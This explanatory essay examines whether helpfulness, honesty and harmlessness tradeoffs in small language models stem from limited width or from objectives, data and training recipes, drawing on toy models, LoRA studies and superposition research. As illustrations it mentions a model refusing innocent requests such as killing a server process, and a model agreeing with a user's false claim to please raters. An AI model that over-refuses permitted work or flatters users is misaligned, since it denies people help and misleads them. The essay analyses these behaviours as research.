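# Capacity Limits and Value Tradeoffs in Small Language Models

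## What does it mean for a tradeoff to come from capacity and not from the objective?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A small language model has comparatively few parameters, typically one to fourteen billion, though there is no agreed cutoff. Developers choose small models because they are cheap to run and fit on modest hardware.

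A value tradeoff is a pattern in which improving a model on one desired quality worsens it on another. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, listed three desired qualities (helpful, honest and harmless) and expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between them. A small model sometimes shows a value tradeoff because it lacks the capacity for both qualities. The same pattern can also come from a reward that favours incompatible answers, poor data, a clumsy training procedure or a faulty test, and a bigger model does not reliably fix any of these.

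### Basic concepts

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the length of that list is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of modelling each feature as a direction in the hidden state. The hidden state is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. If a layer has more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up others, an error called interference. Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities that researchers call capacity. Here, capacity means width, or parameter count where an experiment reports only that.

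Post-training is all the training that follows the initial stage of next-word prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference methods often rely on a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the hidden state at the last token into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to score the answer people preferred higher than the one they rejected. A reward model also has a limited width, so it can run short of capacity, like the model it helps to train. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly.

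A model is calibrated when its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. In Askell and colleagues' example, such a model is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

The last concept is the Pareto frontier. We can plot each model in a collection as a point, with one quality on each axis. A model is on the frontier if no other model in the collection is better on one quality and at least as good on the other. Along the frontier, any gain in one quality comes with a loss in the other.

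### Two frontiers

The result then depends on which policies one plots. These could be all possible policies, meaning all rules for turning prompts into answers, however complicated, or only those that a given architecture can carry out at a given size.

Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) formalize this comparison in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*. They measure a model on each task by its excess risk, its average error minus the lowest average error any function could reach on that task alone. They call the gap between the frontier of all functions and the frontier of a restricted class "multi-objective bias". They also point out that each task may be easy for a small class while a good compromise between the tasks exists only in a larger one. So a small model might do well when trained for helpfulness alone or for harmlessness alone, yet have no setting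 of its weights that achieves both.

An objective conflict is a tradeoff on the frontier of all policies. No model of any size can avoid it, because the training signal rewards incompatible outputs. A capacity conflict is the extra tradeoff that appears when we consider only models of a given size. A larger model trained on the same objective and data could avoid it.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks the model to confirm it. Raters give one point for agreeing and none for correcting the user, while an honesty test does the reverse. A model that agrees with probability *p* earns *p* from the raters and 1 − *p* on honesty, so the two scores add up to one whatever the model's size. If raters gave partial credit for a tactful correction, the model could raise the total above one. But as long as they give the most credit for agreement, no model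 can get full marks on both, so the remedy is to change what the raters reward.

Now suppose a model receives both requests for help with a crime and innocent requests in alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a server. Every prompt has a correct response, and a model that refuses the criminal requests and answers the innocent ones gets full marks for both harmlessness and helpfulness. But if the model is so narrow that both kinds of prompt lead to the same hidden state, it must refuse both with the same probability *r*. It then scores *r* on harmlessness and 1 − *r* on helpfulness. Plotted for every value of *r*, these scores form the same straight line as in the Great Wall case. A wider model that separates the two kinds of prompt can score above that line.

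Shi and colleagues give a geometric example of such a collision. Three features share a two-dimensional hidden state, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If all three are present in equal strength, they sum to zero, which is also the hidden state for an input with none of them. No later computation can distinguish the two inputs. With a third dimension, the features could be at right angles, and the two inputs would have different hidden states.

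A capacity conflict can come in degrees, and exact collisions are an idealisation. Suppose the model's internal reading of "this is harmful" follows one bell curve for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, with equal spread, and the model refuses whenever the reading passes the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the model handles about 69% of each kind correctly. This rises to 84% at two standard deviations and 98% at four. The survey *Multi-objective Deep Learning (2024)* notes that a very large network can in principle resolve the conflict between objectives, and that for some tasks the frontier collapses to a single point. Even a very large network cannot resolve the conflict in the Great Wall case.

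### The existence test

Both definitions concern the best models of a given kind, but training seldom finds them. Most trained models fall short of the frontier for their size, so a tradeoff between two of them may give no information about where that frontier is.

If another model of the same size and architecture is better on both qualities, the observed tradeoff was not a limit of that size. The comparison has to use the same prompts and grading, and the differences have to exceed chance. A true capacity conflict could still begin at performance levels above the better model's, but the result shows that the first model was limited by something other than size, which could have several causes.

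**Data and training recipe.** *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion (2026)* describes an experiment that varied only the training examples. The researchers trained a model first for helpfulness, then for safety on a fixed set of 10,000 examples plus between zero and 5,000 synthetic prompts with several intentions each. With the synthetic data, harmlessness stayed above 97% while the helpfulness win rate rose steadily, to as much as 73%. Data can also hurt both qualities. On *JMedEthicBench (2026)*, a Japanese-language test of medical safety, models specialised for medicine scored lower on both safety and helpfulness than general-purpose models of comparable size.

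Developers usually train for one quality after another, and a later stage can make a model forget what it learned in an earlier one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied a version of the alignment tax, the loss of capability that follows safety training. They trained reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Updating all the weights made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding. They then tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make. A rank-one adapter reached about the same safety and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in a few settings. The models were no bigger, and the safety training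 had far less freedom to change them, so limited capacity is a poor explanation for the original loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute it to full training making many changes that safety does not need, which disturb the weights on which reasoning depends. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also treats the loss as forgetting. However, LoRA no longer helped when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to a model tuned to follow instructions instead of a reasoning model.

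Forgetting also makes the order of training matter. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models that carry out tasks with simulated tools for safety and helpfulness in both orders, keeping size and data the same. When helpfulness training came second, 84% of the earlier safety gain survived, but when safety training came second, only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain did, depending on the training settings.

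Poor optimization can create an apparent tradeoff between two rewards that the model has the capacity to satisfy together. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each question, adds up the rewards of each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase the difference between satisfying one reward and satisfying both. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth zero or one. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a single reward, the training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. The signals are the same if the other answer earns both rewards. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the signal in the second case. On a competition mathematics test, this change raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for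 a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and more of the answers stayed within the length limit. Part of the apparent tradeoff between accuracy and brevity at those sizes therefore came from how GRPO normalises rewards.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to balance helpfulness against a second quality. On UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, every trained model scored worse than its starting point on the second quality, whether that was honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. The answers had also become very long and repetitive, up to about 970 words. They then generated new answers from the same trained models with a setting that suppresses repetition. Length fell by more than half, and scores on both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15. This passes the existence test in an extreme form, since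 the weights had not changed. Because the wording and content changed along with the length, it is unclear whether the grader had penalised repetition unfairly or the new answers were really better, but neither explanation involves the size of the model.

### Why a failed search proves little

The existence test can rule out a capacity limit with a single better model, but it can't prove that a limit exists, because that would require ruling out every setting of the weights, and nobody can search them all. A mathematical argument can sometimes rule them all out in a toy case, such as three features in two dimensions. For a trained language model, a failed search is evidence of a limit only to the extent that the search was thorough.

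Plaut tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters across 480 combinations of model, training order, adapter rank, evaluator and other settings. Helpfulness fell as safety rose, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once produced another point on the same line. Yet the training data contained fairly simple behaviour that scored well on both: using the tools to gather information, then offering the user clear options before acting. Plaut does not settle on a cause, which could be a weakness of DPO, too little data (joint training had far fewer usable pairs than the other training sets), a real interaction between safety and helpfulness, or something else. All the runs also used adapters instead of updating every weight. I would not conclude from this result that model size caused the tradeoff, although the result does not rule that out.

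Comparing a model trained for two goals with models trained for only one has the same weakness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models (2026)* reports that reward models trained on both goals often fell well short of the single-goal models, which suggests that the goals interfere with each other. A capacity conflict would produce that shortfall, but so would contradictory labels or a training procedure that handles mixed data badly.

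### What each cause predicts

An experimenter can learn more by changing one thing at a time, either widening the model with the same objective or changing the objective at the same width.

| Cause | Wider model, same objective and data | New objective, same width |
|---|---|---|
| Objective conflict | The tradeoff stays | It disappears once one answer can earn both rewards |
| Capacity conflict | The tradeoff shrinks | It stays, unless the new objective needs fewer distinctions |
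| Data or recipe | No fixed direction; missing examples are still missing | It stays, unless new data comes with the objective |
| Forgetting | It may shrink, which looks like a capacity conflict | It depends on the order and extent of the updates |
| Poor optimization | No fixed direction | It can change with the scale of the rewards alone |
| Benchmark artefact | It follows the quirk, such as answer length | It stays until the grading or the generation settings change |

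Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, ran the width experiment on small image networks. Each image overlaid two items, and naming each item was a separate task. They compared one network trained on both tasks with separate networks trained on one task each, using a combined score. For pairs of handwritten digits, the joint network scored lower by 0.0102 at half the standard width, 0.0083 at standard width, 0.0016 at ten times and 0.0013 at fifty times, which is roughly what we would expect if the tasks compete for capacity. For a digit overlaid with a piece of clothing, the gap fell from 0.0428 to 0.0184 at ten times the width, but rose to 0.0230 at fifty times.

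That plateau can hardly come from an objective conflict, though it looks like one, because each item had its own output and a correct answer to one never ruled out a correct answer to the other. Ruchte and Grabocka suspect that the dissimilarity of the tasks matters. They also widened only the convolutional layers, so another shared part of the network may still have lacked capacity. Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) derives a similar ambiguity from theory. If features are linear directions, the tax splits into a fixed part and a part that shrinks roughly as *m*/*d*, where *d* is the width and *m* is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. Young proposes plotting the tax against width to tell the two parts apart. But if *m* grows in proportion to *d*, the second part does not shrink either. A gap that closes as width grows is therefore better evidence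 for a capacity conflict than a plateau is for an objective conflict.

It is hard to change only the width of a language model. Askell and colleagues trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters on the same amount of text, which is a cleaner comparison than one between unrelated products, but they kept width at 128 times the number of layers, so depth grew too. A wider model can also need more data. Wegel and colleagues show that, for some ways of measuring error, the number of labelled examples has to grow with the complexity of the model class. So on a fixed dataset, a wider model may have a better frontier but end up further from it.

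Changing the objective at a fixed width is easier, and Tsoi and Dönmez did so on HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores. Before training, they measured how often two objectives favour different answers from the same pair, which they call the preference-pair conflict rate. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting they tried. Helpfulness and concision disagreed on 77.4%, and no weighting improved both under the main training setup. The base model had 7 billion parameters in each case, so the difference came from the objective. However, the rate only compares the two answers in a pair, and a third answer that is short and complete might satisfy both objectives. A high rate therefore suggests an objective conflict but doesn't prove one.

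## Can a shared bottleneck create a tradeoff by itself?

A layer that is too narrow can force a tradeoff between two tasks even if their correct answers are compatible, the data is unlimited and training finds the best weights. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this.

### Two tasks, one hidden unit

The network receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which vary independently around zero with a variance of one. Task 1 is to output *x*₁ and task 2 is to output *x*₂. Both tasks share one hidden unit:

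*h* = *x*₁ cos φ + *x*₂ sin φ

Training sets the angle φ. Each task has its own linear head, which multiplies *h* by a constant, so the formula covers every useful linear mix of the two inputs.

The best constant for task 1 is cos φ, the covariance between *x*₁ and *h*. This leaves a mean squared error of 1 − cos²φ, or sin²φ. Likewise, the error on task 2 is cos²φ, so the two errors add up to one at every angle. At φ = 0 the network solves task 1 perfectly and does no better on task 2 than always answering zero. At 30 degrees the errors are 0.25 and 0.75, and at 45 degrees they are 0.5 each.

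With a second hidden unit, one unit can carry *x*₁ and the other *x*₂, and both errors fall to zero. The objective and the data are unchanged, so the tradeoff was a capacity conflict, where capacity means the width of the shared layer.

A capacity conflict of this kind can be mistaken for a problem with the objective. Suppose the training loss weights task 1 by 0.51 and task 2 by 0.49. The weighted loss is lowest at φ = 0, so the best network solves task 1 and fails completely at task 2. Swapping the weights reverses the result. With two hidden units, however, the best network solves both tasks under either weighting.

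The argument depends on the hidden unit being linear. In principle, one number with unlimited precision could hold both inputs, for instance by interleaving their digits, and a complex enough head could recover them. Noise and rounding make this impractical. Nonlinear networks can also use superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, if few of those features are active at once.

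### Related, identical and opposite tasks

The size of the loss depends on how similar the tasks are. Suppose task 2 has a new target that also has variance one and has correlation ρ with *x*₁. With one hidden unit, the lowest possible total error is 1 − |ρ|. Identical tasks (ρ = 1) don't conflict. Tasks with exactly opposite labels (ρ = −1) don't conflict either if they have separate heads, because one head can multiply *h* by 1 and the other by −1.

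Opposite labels are a problem when the tasks also share the output. If the network's only output is *c* times *x*₁, its error is (1 − *c*)² on the task with target *x*₁ and (1 + *c*)² on the task with target −*x*₁. The total is always at least two. Adding hidden units cannot lower this minimum, because one unit already carries *x*₁ exactly.

| Targets | Output | Lowest total error, one hidden unit | Lowest total error, two hidden units |
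|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Separate heads | 1 | 0 |
| Two targets with a correlation of 0.5 | Separate heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₁ | Separate heads | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and −*x*₁ | Separate heads | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ and −*x*₁ | One shared output | 2 | 2 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generalize the last row in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*. If a network shares everything, including its output, and can produce any set of predictions, the square roots of its two losses add up to the distance between the two sets of labels everywhere on its Pareto frontier. With separate heads, a flexible enough network can bring both training losses to zero.

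A language model has only one output layer, but the prompt can serve the same purpose as separate heads by indicating which task to perform. Two requirements therefore conflict in models of every size only if they call for different answers to the same prompt, as in the Great Wall case.

### Why more width is not always better

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) extends the analysis to *k* regression tasks that share a layer of *r* linear units and have separate heads. If *r* is at least *k*, the layer can hold the best solution to every task at once. If *r* is smaller and the tasks are unrelated, as *x*₁ and *x*₂ are, the lowest total error is *k* − *r*, so ten such tasks that share seven units have a total error of at least three.

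Wu and colleagues recommend keeping *r* below *k*. With *r* at or above *k*, the network can become *k* separate models, and no task benefits from another task's data. That is harmless when every task has plenty of examples. But a task with few examples will overfit if it has its own unit, whereas in a narrower layer it has to use directions that the other tasks' data helped to estimate. So a narrow layer hurts unrelated tasks but can help related ones that have little data.

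Positive transfer means that training on one task improves another, and negative transfer means that it makes the other worse. Negative transfer can occur even between similar tasks. In a simulation with one shared unit, Wu and colleagues paired regression tasks whose ideal weights were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Adding data from one task helped the other when the two tasks' inputs varied mainly along the same directions. When the directions differed, the added data hurt at first and helped only once there was a lot of it.

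Wu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on six sentence-classification tasks such as rating film reviews and identifying types of question. The best widths for six separate networks added up to 1,205, while one shared network did best at width 100 and had higher average accuracy (85.1% against 82.6%). But accuracy on question types fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The separate network for that task had also done best at width 100, so the other five tasks may have taken up capacity that it needed. They chose the shared width for its average accuracy, and the comparison does not show whether a wider layer would have restored the lost seven points.

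Wang and colleagues found that increasing a model's size can first help and then hurt in a single experiment. They created two regression tasks from sine waves, with a few frequencies common to both tasks, and gave each task its own stack of layers, or tower, on top of two shared layers. As they deepened the towers from zero to nine hidden layers, the frontier on unseen data first improved and then got worse. Enlarging the shared layers or widening the network produced a similar pattern.

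Wang and colleagues attribute the later decline to weaker sharing. A large tower can fit its task almost alone, so the shared layers learn less that both tasks can use. A shortage of capacity cannot explain the decline. To test a remedy, they attached a second, much smaller tower to each task during training and discarded it afterwards. The final networks were no larger than before, but their frontiers on unseen data improved at every size, and the biggest networks gained most. Each of the original networks had therefore performed below what its size allowed.

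### Wider networks on real data

Most controlled experiments that vary the size of a shared network date from before 2025. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the experiments isolate the effect of size well.

Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, trained image classifiers at four widths, from 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters. They used three datasets with equal numbers of classes and training images, and gave each network a separate head for each dataset. They trained 108 networks on pairs of datasets and compared them with networks trained on one dataset alone. They split the change in accuracy into two parts, interference and transfer. Interference is the share of images that the single-dataset network classified correctly and the joint network got wrong, so the term refers here to the networks' answers, not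 to overlap between their features. Transfer is the share of the single-dataset network's mistakes that the joint network corrected.

Wider joint networks lost fewer correct answers and fixed more mistakes, while the narrowest lost accuracy overall. At the greatest width, joint training raised accuracy in every case but one. Networks that gave all datasets equal weight still did worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but two methods that adjust those weights during training removed that loss. At the three smaller widths, the choice of weighting did not significantly affect accuracy. A capacity limit would produce this pattern, since better weighting cannot help much until the network has enough capacity for both tasks.

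Some of the fall in lost answers might have occurred without a second dataset, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts also disagree about some images, and they probably disagree less as they become more accurate. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 alone rose from 42% to 70% across the four widths. The change in overall accuracy from a loss to a gain does not have this problem.

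Width made no such difference in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Each task was to predict which YouTube users belonged to a particular community from a map of the links between them. The tasks shared a network but had separate heads. Li and colleagues took a pair of tasks with strong negative transfer and widened the hidden layer in steps from 32 to 2,048 units. Joint training gave worse results than separate training at every width.

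According to Wu and colleagues, two linear tasks need only two units, so insufficient width is unlikely to explain the negative transfer at a width of 2,048. The tasks also have separate heads, which rules out a conflict between objectives like the Great Wall one. Li and colleagues attribute the negative transfer to differences in the data: the pattern of links around a user varies sharply between communities, so the shared network has to process very different inputs. The training data was also small, with a tenth of each community's members as positive examples. Li and colleagues chose this pair because it had the strongest negative transfer in a sample of ten, so the result shows that negative transfer can persist after a 64-fold increase in width, but not that it usually does.

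### Adding languages to one model

Multilingual models provide the closest parallel to a language model with several desired qualities, because one network and one output layer serve every language. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) varied model size and the amount of data separately. Their four models had the same number of layers but different widths, giving them from 11 million to about 704 million parameters. They compared a model trained only to translate English into Spanish with one trained on other languages as well.

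When Spanish made up a fifth of about 75 million sentence pairs, the extra languages severely hurt Spanish performance at 11 and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and helped at 704 million. With a quarter of the Spanish data and similar proportions, the crossover came at a smaller model size, and the 44-million-parameter model behaved much like the 176-million-parameter model had on the full data. The model size needed to avoid harm therefore depends on the amount of training data, and no fixed number of parameters is enough in general.

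Shaham and colleagues also varied how often training sampled the rarer languages. In the two smaller models, sampling them more often usually improved performance on those languages and worsened it on the common ones. In the two larger models, heavy oversampling often involved no such tradeoff, because it was worse for both groups than keeping the proportions close to those of the data.

Later work extends the pattern to general language models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. With the total amount of text fixed, the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, but each added language also left less text for the others. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a study of rewriting informal spellings in standard form, performance at twelve languages fell by about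 40% when the total data grew with the number of languages and by about 52% when it did not. Data volume was therefore not the whole cause, but the design could not separate the effect of too few parameters from that of overlap between the languages' representations.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each language the same number of training tokens whether the model learned 12 languages or 200, so adding languages didn't reduce the data for each one. They increased capacity by replacing each feed-forward block, a standard part of a layer, with up to 32 alternatives called experts. The model sends each token to only one expert, so adding experts adds many parameters but leaves the model's width and the computation per token about the same. With 32 experts, the penalty for going from 12 to 200 languages was 83% smaller than in an ordinary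 model.

This is strong evidence of a capacity conflict. The hidden state was no wider, so most of the penalty must have come from too few stored parameters rather than too little width. That fits a theorem in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure (2026)*, which shows that a representation space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. But the theorem concerns representations that could exist, and training may not find them. Averages can also hide losses. In one representative case, Dag and colleagues found that performance on many of the original languages was still worse after the average had recovered.

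### Adapter rank as capacity

If several tasks share a LoRA adapter, its limited rank is a bottleneck much like the hidden layer in the two-task example. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats the adapter as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information about the input. Adding up the information that the channel provides about each task's label gives a total that obeys a simple limit:

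total information about the labels ≤ channel capacity + redundancy between the labels

Redundancy is the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero if the labels are independent. Suppose two tasks each have a yes-or-no label, with both values equally likely, and the channel carries one bit. If the labels always agree, the redundancy is one bit, so the total information about the two labels can reach two bits because the same bit gives both labels. If the labels are independent, the total cannot exceed one bit, and any information about one label reduces the maximum possible information about the other. In general, *T* independent tasks that need *b* bits each require a capacity of at least *T* × *b* bits.

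To connect bits to rank, Khan adds random noise to the adapter's signal. Without noise, a single continuous number could carry unlimited information, as with the interleaved digits. With noise, the capacity at rank *r* is at most (*r*/2) log₂(1 + *S*/*r*), where *S* reflects the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If *S* is 10, the limit is 1.7 bits at rank 1, 5.0 bits at rank 10 and 6.9 bits at rank 100, and it never exceeds about 7.2 bits. Extra rank therefore adds little capacity unless the signal also becomes stronger.

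Khan tested the idea on BERT, a small language model from 2018, by training adapters to detect twelve emotions in text. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a text with the emotion above one without it. With a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708, while several adapters for groups of related emotions scored 0.821. On eight language tasks that were more varied, giving each task its own adapter improved results by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

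These results support the advice to group related tasks, but they are poor evidence that rank was the bottleneck. On the eight varied tasks, the shared adapter scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64. On the emotions, its score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32. A plateau is consistent with Khan's formula, but a decline suggests that training was at fault. Separate adapters also give each group of tasks its own hidden states, so the two setups differed in more than how they divided the rank.

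Rank mattered more in Liu, Chang and Wu's *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025). They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ten categories of language task and tested them on difficult reasoning problems. A single shared adapter scored 43.2 at rank 4, 46.7 at rank 8 and 49.5 at rank 10, where it matched or nearly matched more elaborate designs with several components and a similar number of trainable parameters. In a further comparison, a rank-8 adapter was trained with an extra loss that pulled the tasks' internal representations together. It scored 50.3, while an ordinary rank-10 adapter scored 48.4, so the larger adapter had not reached the limit of its rank.

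The right rank also differs between tasks. In *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning (2026)*, a robot-control model with a shared adapter succeeded more often as the adapter's rank rose, but the benefit varied widely across four manipulation tasks.

A higher rank can even hurt when a model learns tasks one after another. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild (2026)* reports that, with ordinary training, higher-rank adapters used directions that overlapped more between tasks, so a new task could overwrite more of an old one. A training method designed to keep the tasks' directions apart held the overlap almost constant as rank increased. The finding agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results for rank-one adapters.

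## How do networks store more features than dimensions, and how full are small models?

A single linear unit can serve only one of two unrelated tasks. Adding a simple nonlinear step lets the same unit serve both almost perfectly, as long as the two inputs rarely occur together. Because of this effect, called superposition, a layer's width does not directly limit how many features it can store.

### A toy model

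Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network received the values of *d* features, compressed them into a hidden state of width *m*, with *m* smaller than *d*, and tried to recover the original values. (In Young's formula for the alignment tax, *d* stood for width. Here it counts features.)

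If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix *W* and *x* is the list of values, the encoder produces the hidden state *h* = *Wx*. The decoder then computes

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

For each feature, *W*ᵀ*h* measures how far the hidden state points in that feature's direction. The decoder adds a constant bias *b*, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. In the training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between zero and one. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

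In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions to store 20 features, each 70% as important as the one before. Without ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With ReLU, it did the same if every feature was always present. But as the features became rarer, the network began to store more than five, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, and eventually the most important ones overlapped too.

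Storing another feature removes the error that comes from ignoring it, but it also adds interference. When only one feature is present, ReLU removes much of this interference, because an absent feature whose direction points away from the hidden state gets a negative reading, which ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive readings. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with several features at once, and as features become rarer, the frequency of these inputs falls much faster than that of the features themselves.

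### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two independent features each equal one with probability *p* and zero otherwise, and the hidden state is a single number.

The network can store the first feature and always read the second as zero. The squared error is then one whenever the second feature is present, so the expected error is *p*. The network can instead store the features in opposite directions, so that *h* is the first value minus the second. The decoder then reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, the four cases are as follows.

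| Features present | Probability | *h* when storing both | Error when storing one | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0099 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0099 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected error | | | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Storing both features makes the expected error fifty times smaller. The remaining error all comes from the one input in 10,000 where both features are present and cancel out. No decoder could recover them, because the hidden state is the same as for an input with neither. In general, the expected error from storing both is 2*p*², which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

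The benefit depends on ReLU. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance no matter how rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains 99% of it at *p* = 0.01. Researchers often look for features with linear probes, which are linear readouts of the hidden state, so a low probe score does not prove that a feature is missing.

The calculation also assumes that the features are independent. If each is still present in 1% of inputs, but half of the inputs that contain one also contain the other, the error from storing both is 0.01 and there is no longer an advantage to doing so. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without error, so overlap could make two values interfere with each other mainly on prompts that involve both.

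Elhage and colleagues trained networks on almost the same problem while varying how rare both features were and how important the second one was. Each network either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first. The outcome changed abruptly as rarity and importance varied. In another experiment, five equally important features formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

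Width limits how much these networks can store, while the data and the objective determine which features they drop. A modest change in how often a feature appears in training can determine whether the network stores it. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

The overlap of two directions of length one is their dot product, which is zero if they are at right angles and one if they coincide. For *d* features in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*, Shi and colleagues give the minimum for the total squared overlap, counting each pair twice:

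total squared overlap ≥ *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*

The proof uses a table of the overlaps between all pairs of directions, with *d* rows and *d* columns. Each direction's overlap with itself is one, so the diagonal entries, and therefore the eigenvalues, add up to *d*. At most *m* eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the directions have only *m* dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at *d*²/*m*, when *m* eigenvalues equal *d*/*m* each. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for the squared overlaps between different directions.

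The total for two features in one dimension is at least 2, and the opposite directions in the worked example reach this minimum. In two dimensions, the minimum is 1.5 for three features, which the triangle reaches, and 7.5 for five features, which the regular pentagon reaches.

Dividing the minimum by the number of entries off the diagonal, *d*(*d* − 1), gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average, which gives the Welch bound:

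largest overlap ≥ √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1)))

When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√*m*, which is also the typical overlap of random directions (about 0.022 at a width of 2,048). With ten times as many features as dimensions, the best arrangement has an average squared overlap only about 10% below that of random directions. With more features than that, training can still affect which features overlap, but it can hardly lower the average.

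A single small overlap causes little error, but the errors from many active features add up. If *k* features are active at strength one and their directions are random, the typical error in reading another feature is √(*k*/*m*). The next table applies this formula to four open models, using widths from *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026).

| Model | Width | Typical overlap | Typical error, 20 active features | Typical error, 100 active features |
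|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

These figures assume that positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If they all have the same sign, the error is *k*/√*m*. At a width of 2,048, 100 active features would then produce an error of 2.2, more than twice the strength of the feature being read. A linear readout that must work for every combination of *k* features therefore needs a width that grows roughly with *k*². Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues (2026) that no single linear readout can do much better. A decoder that identifies which features are active on each input needs a width roughly proportional to *k*. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of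 features. Width therefore limits how many features a model can use at once much more tightly than how many it can store.

Sparsity no longer helps if every feature varies on every input. Wu and colleagues' limit for unrelated tasks then applies to unrelated features too. If each feature has a variance of one, a linear readout has a total error of at least *d* − *m*.

### Computing with stored features

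A model also has to combine the features it stores. To classify "killing a process on a server" as harmless, it has to detect a violent word and a computing context together, which is a logical AND of two features. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose theorem Shi and colleagues review, proved that computing many such combinations can require far more width than storing the results.

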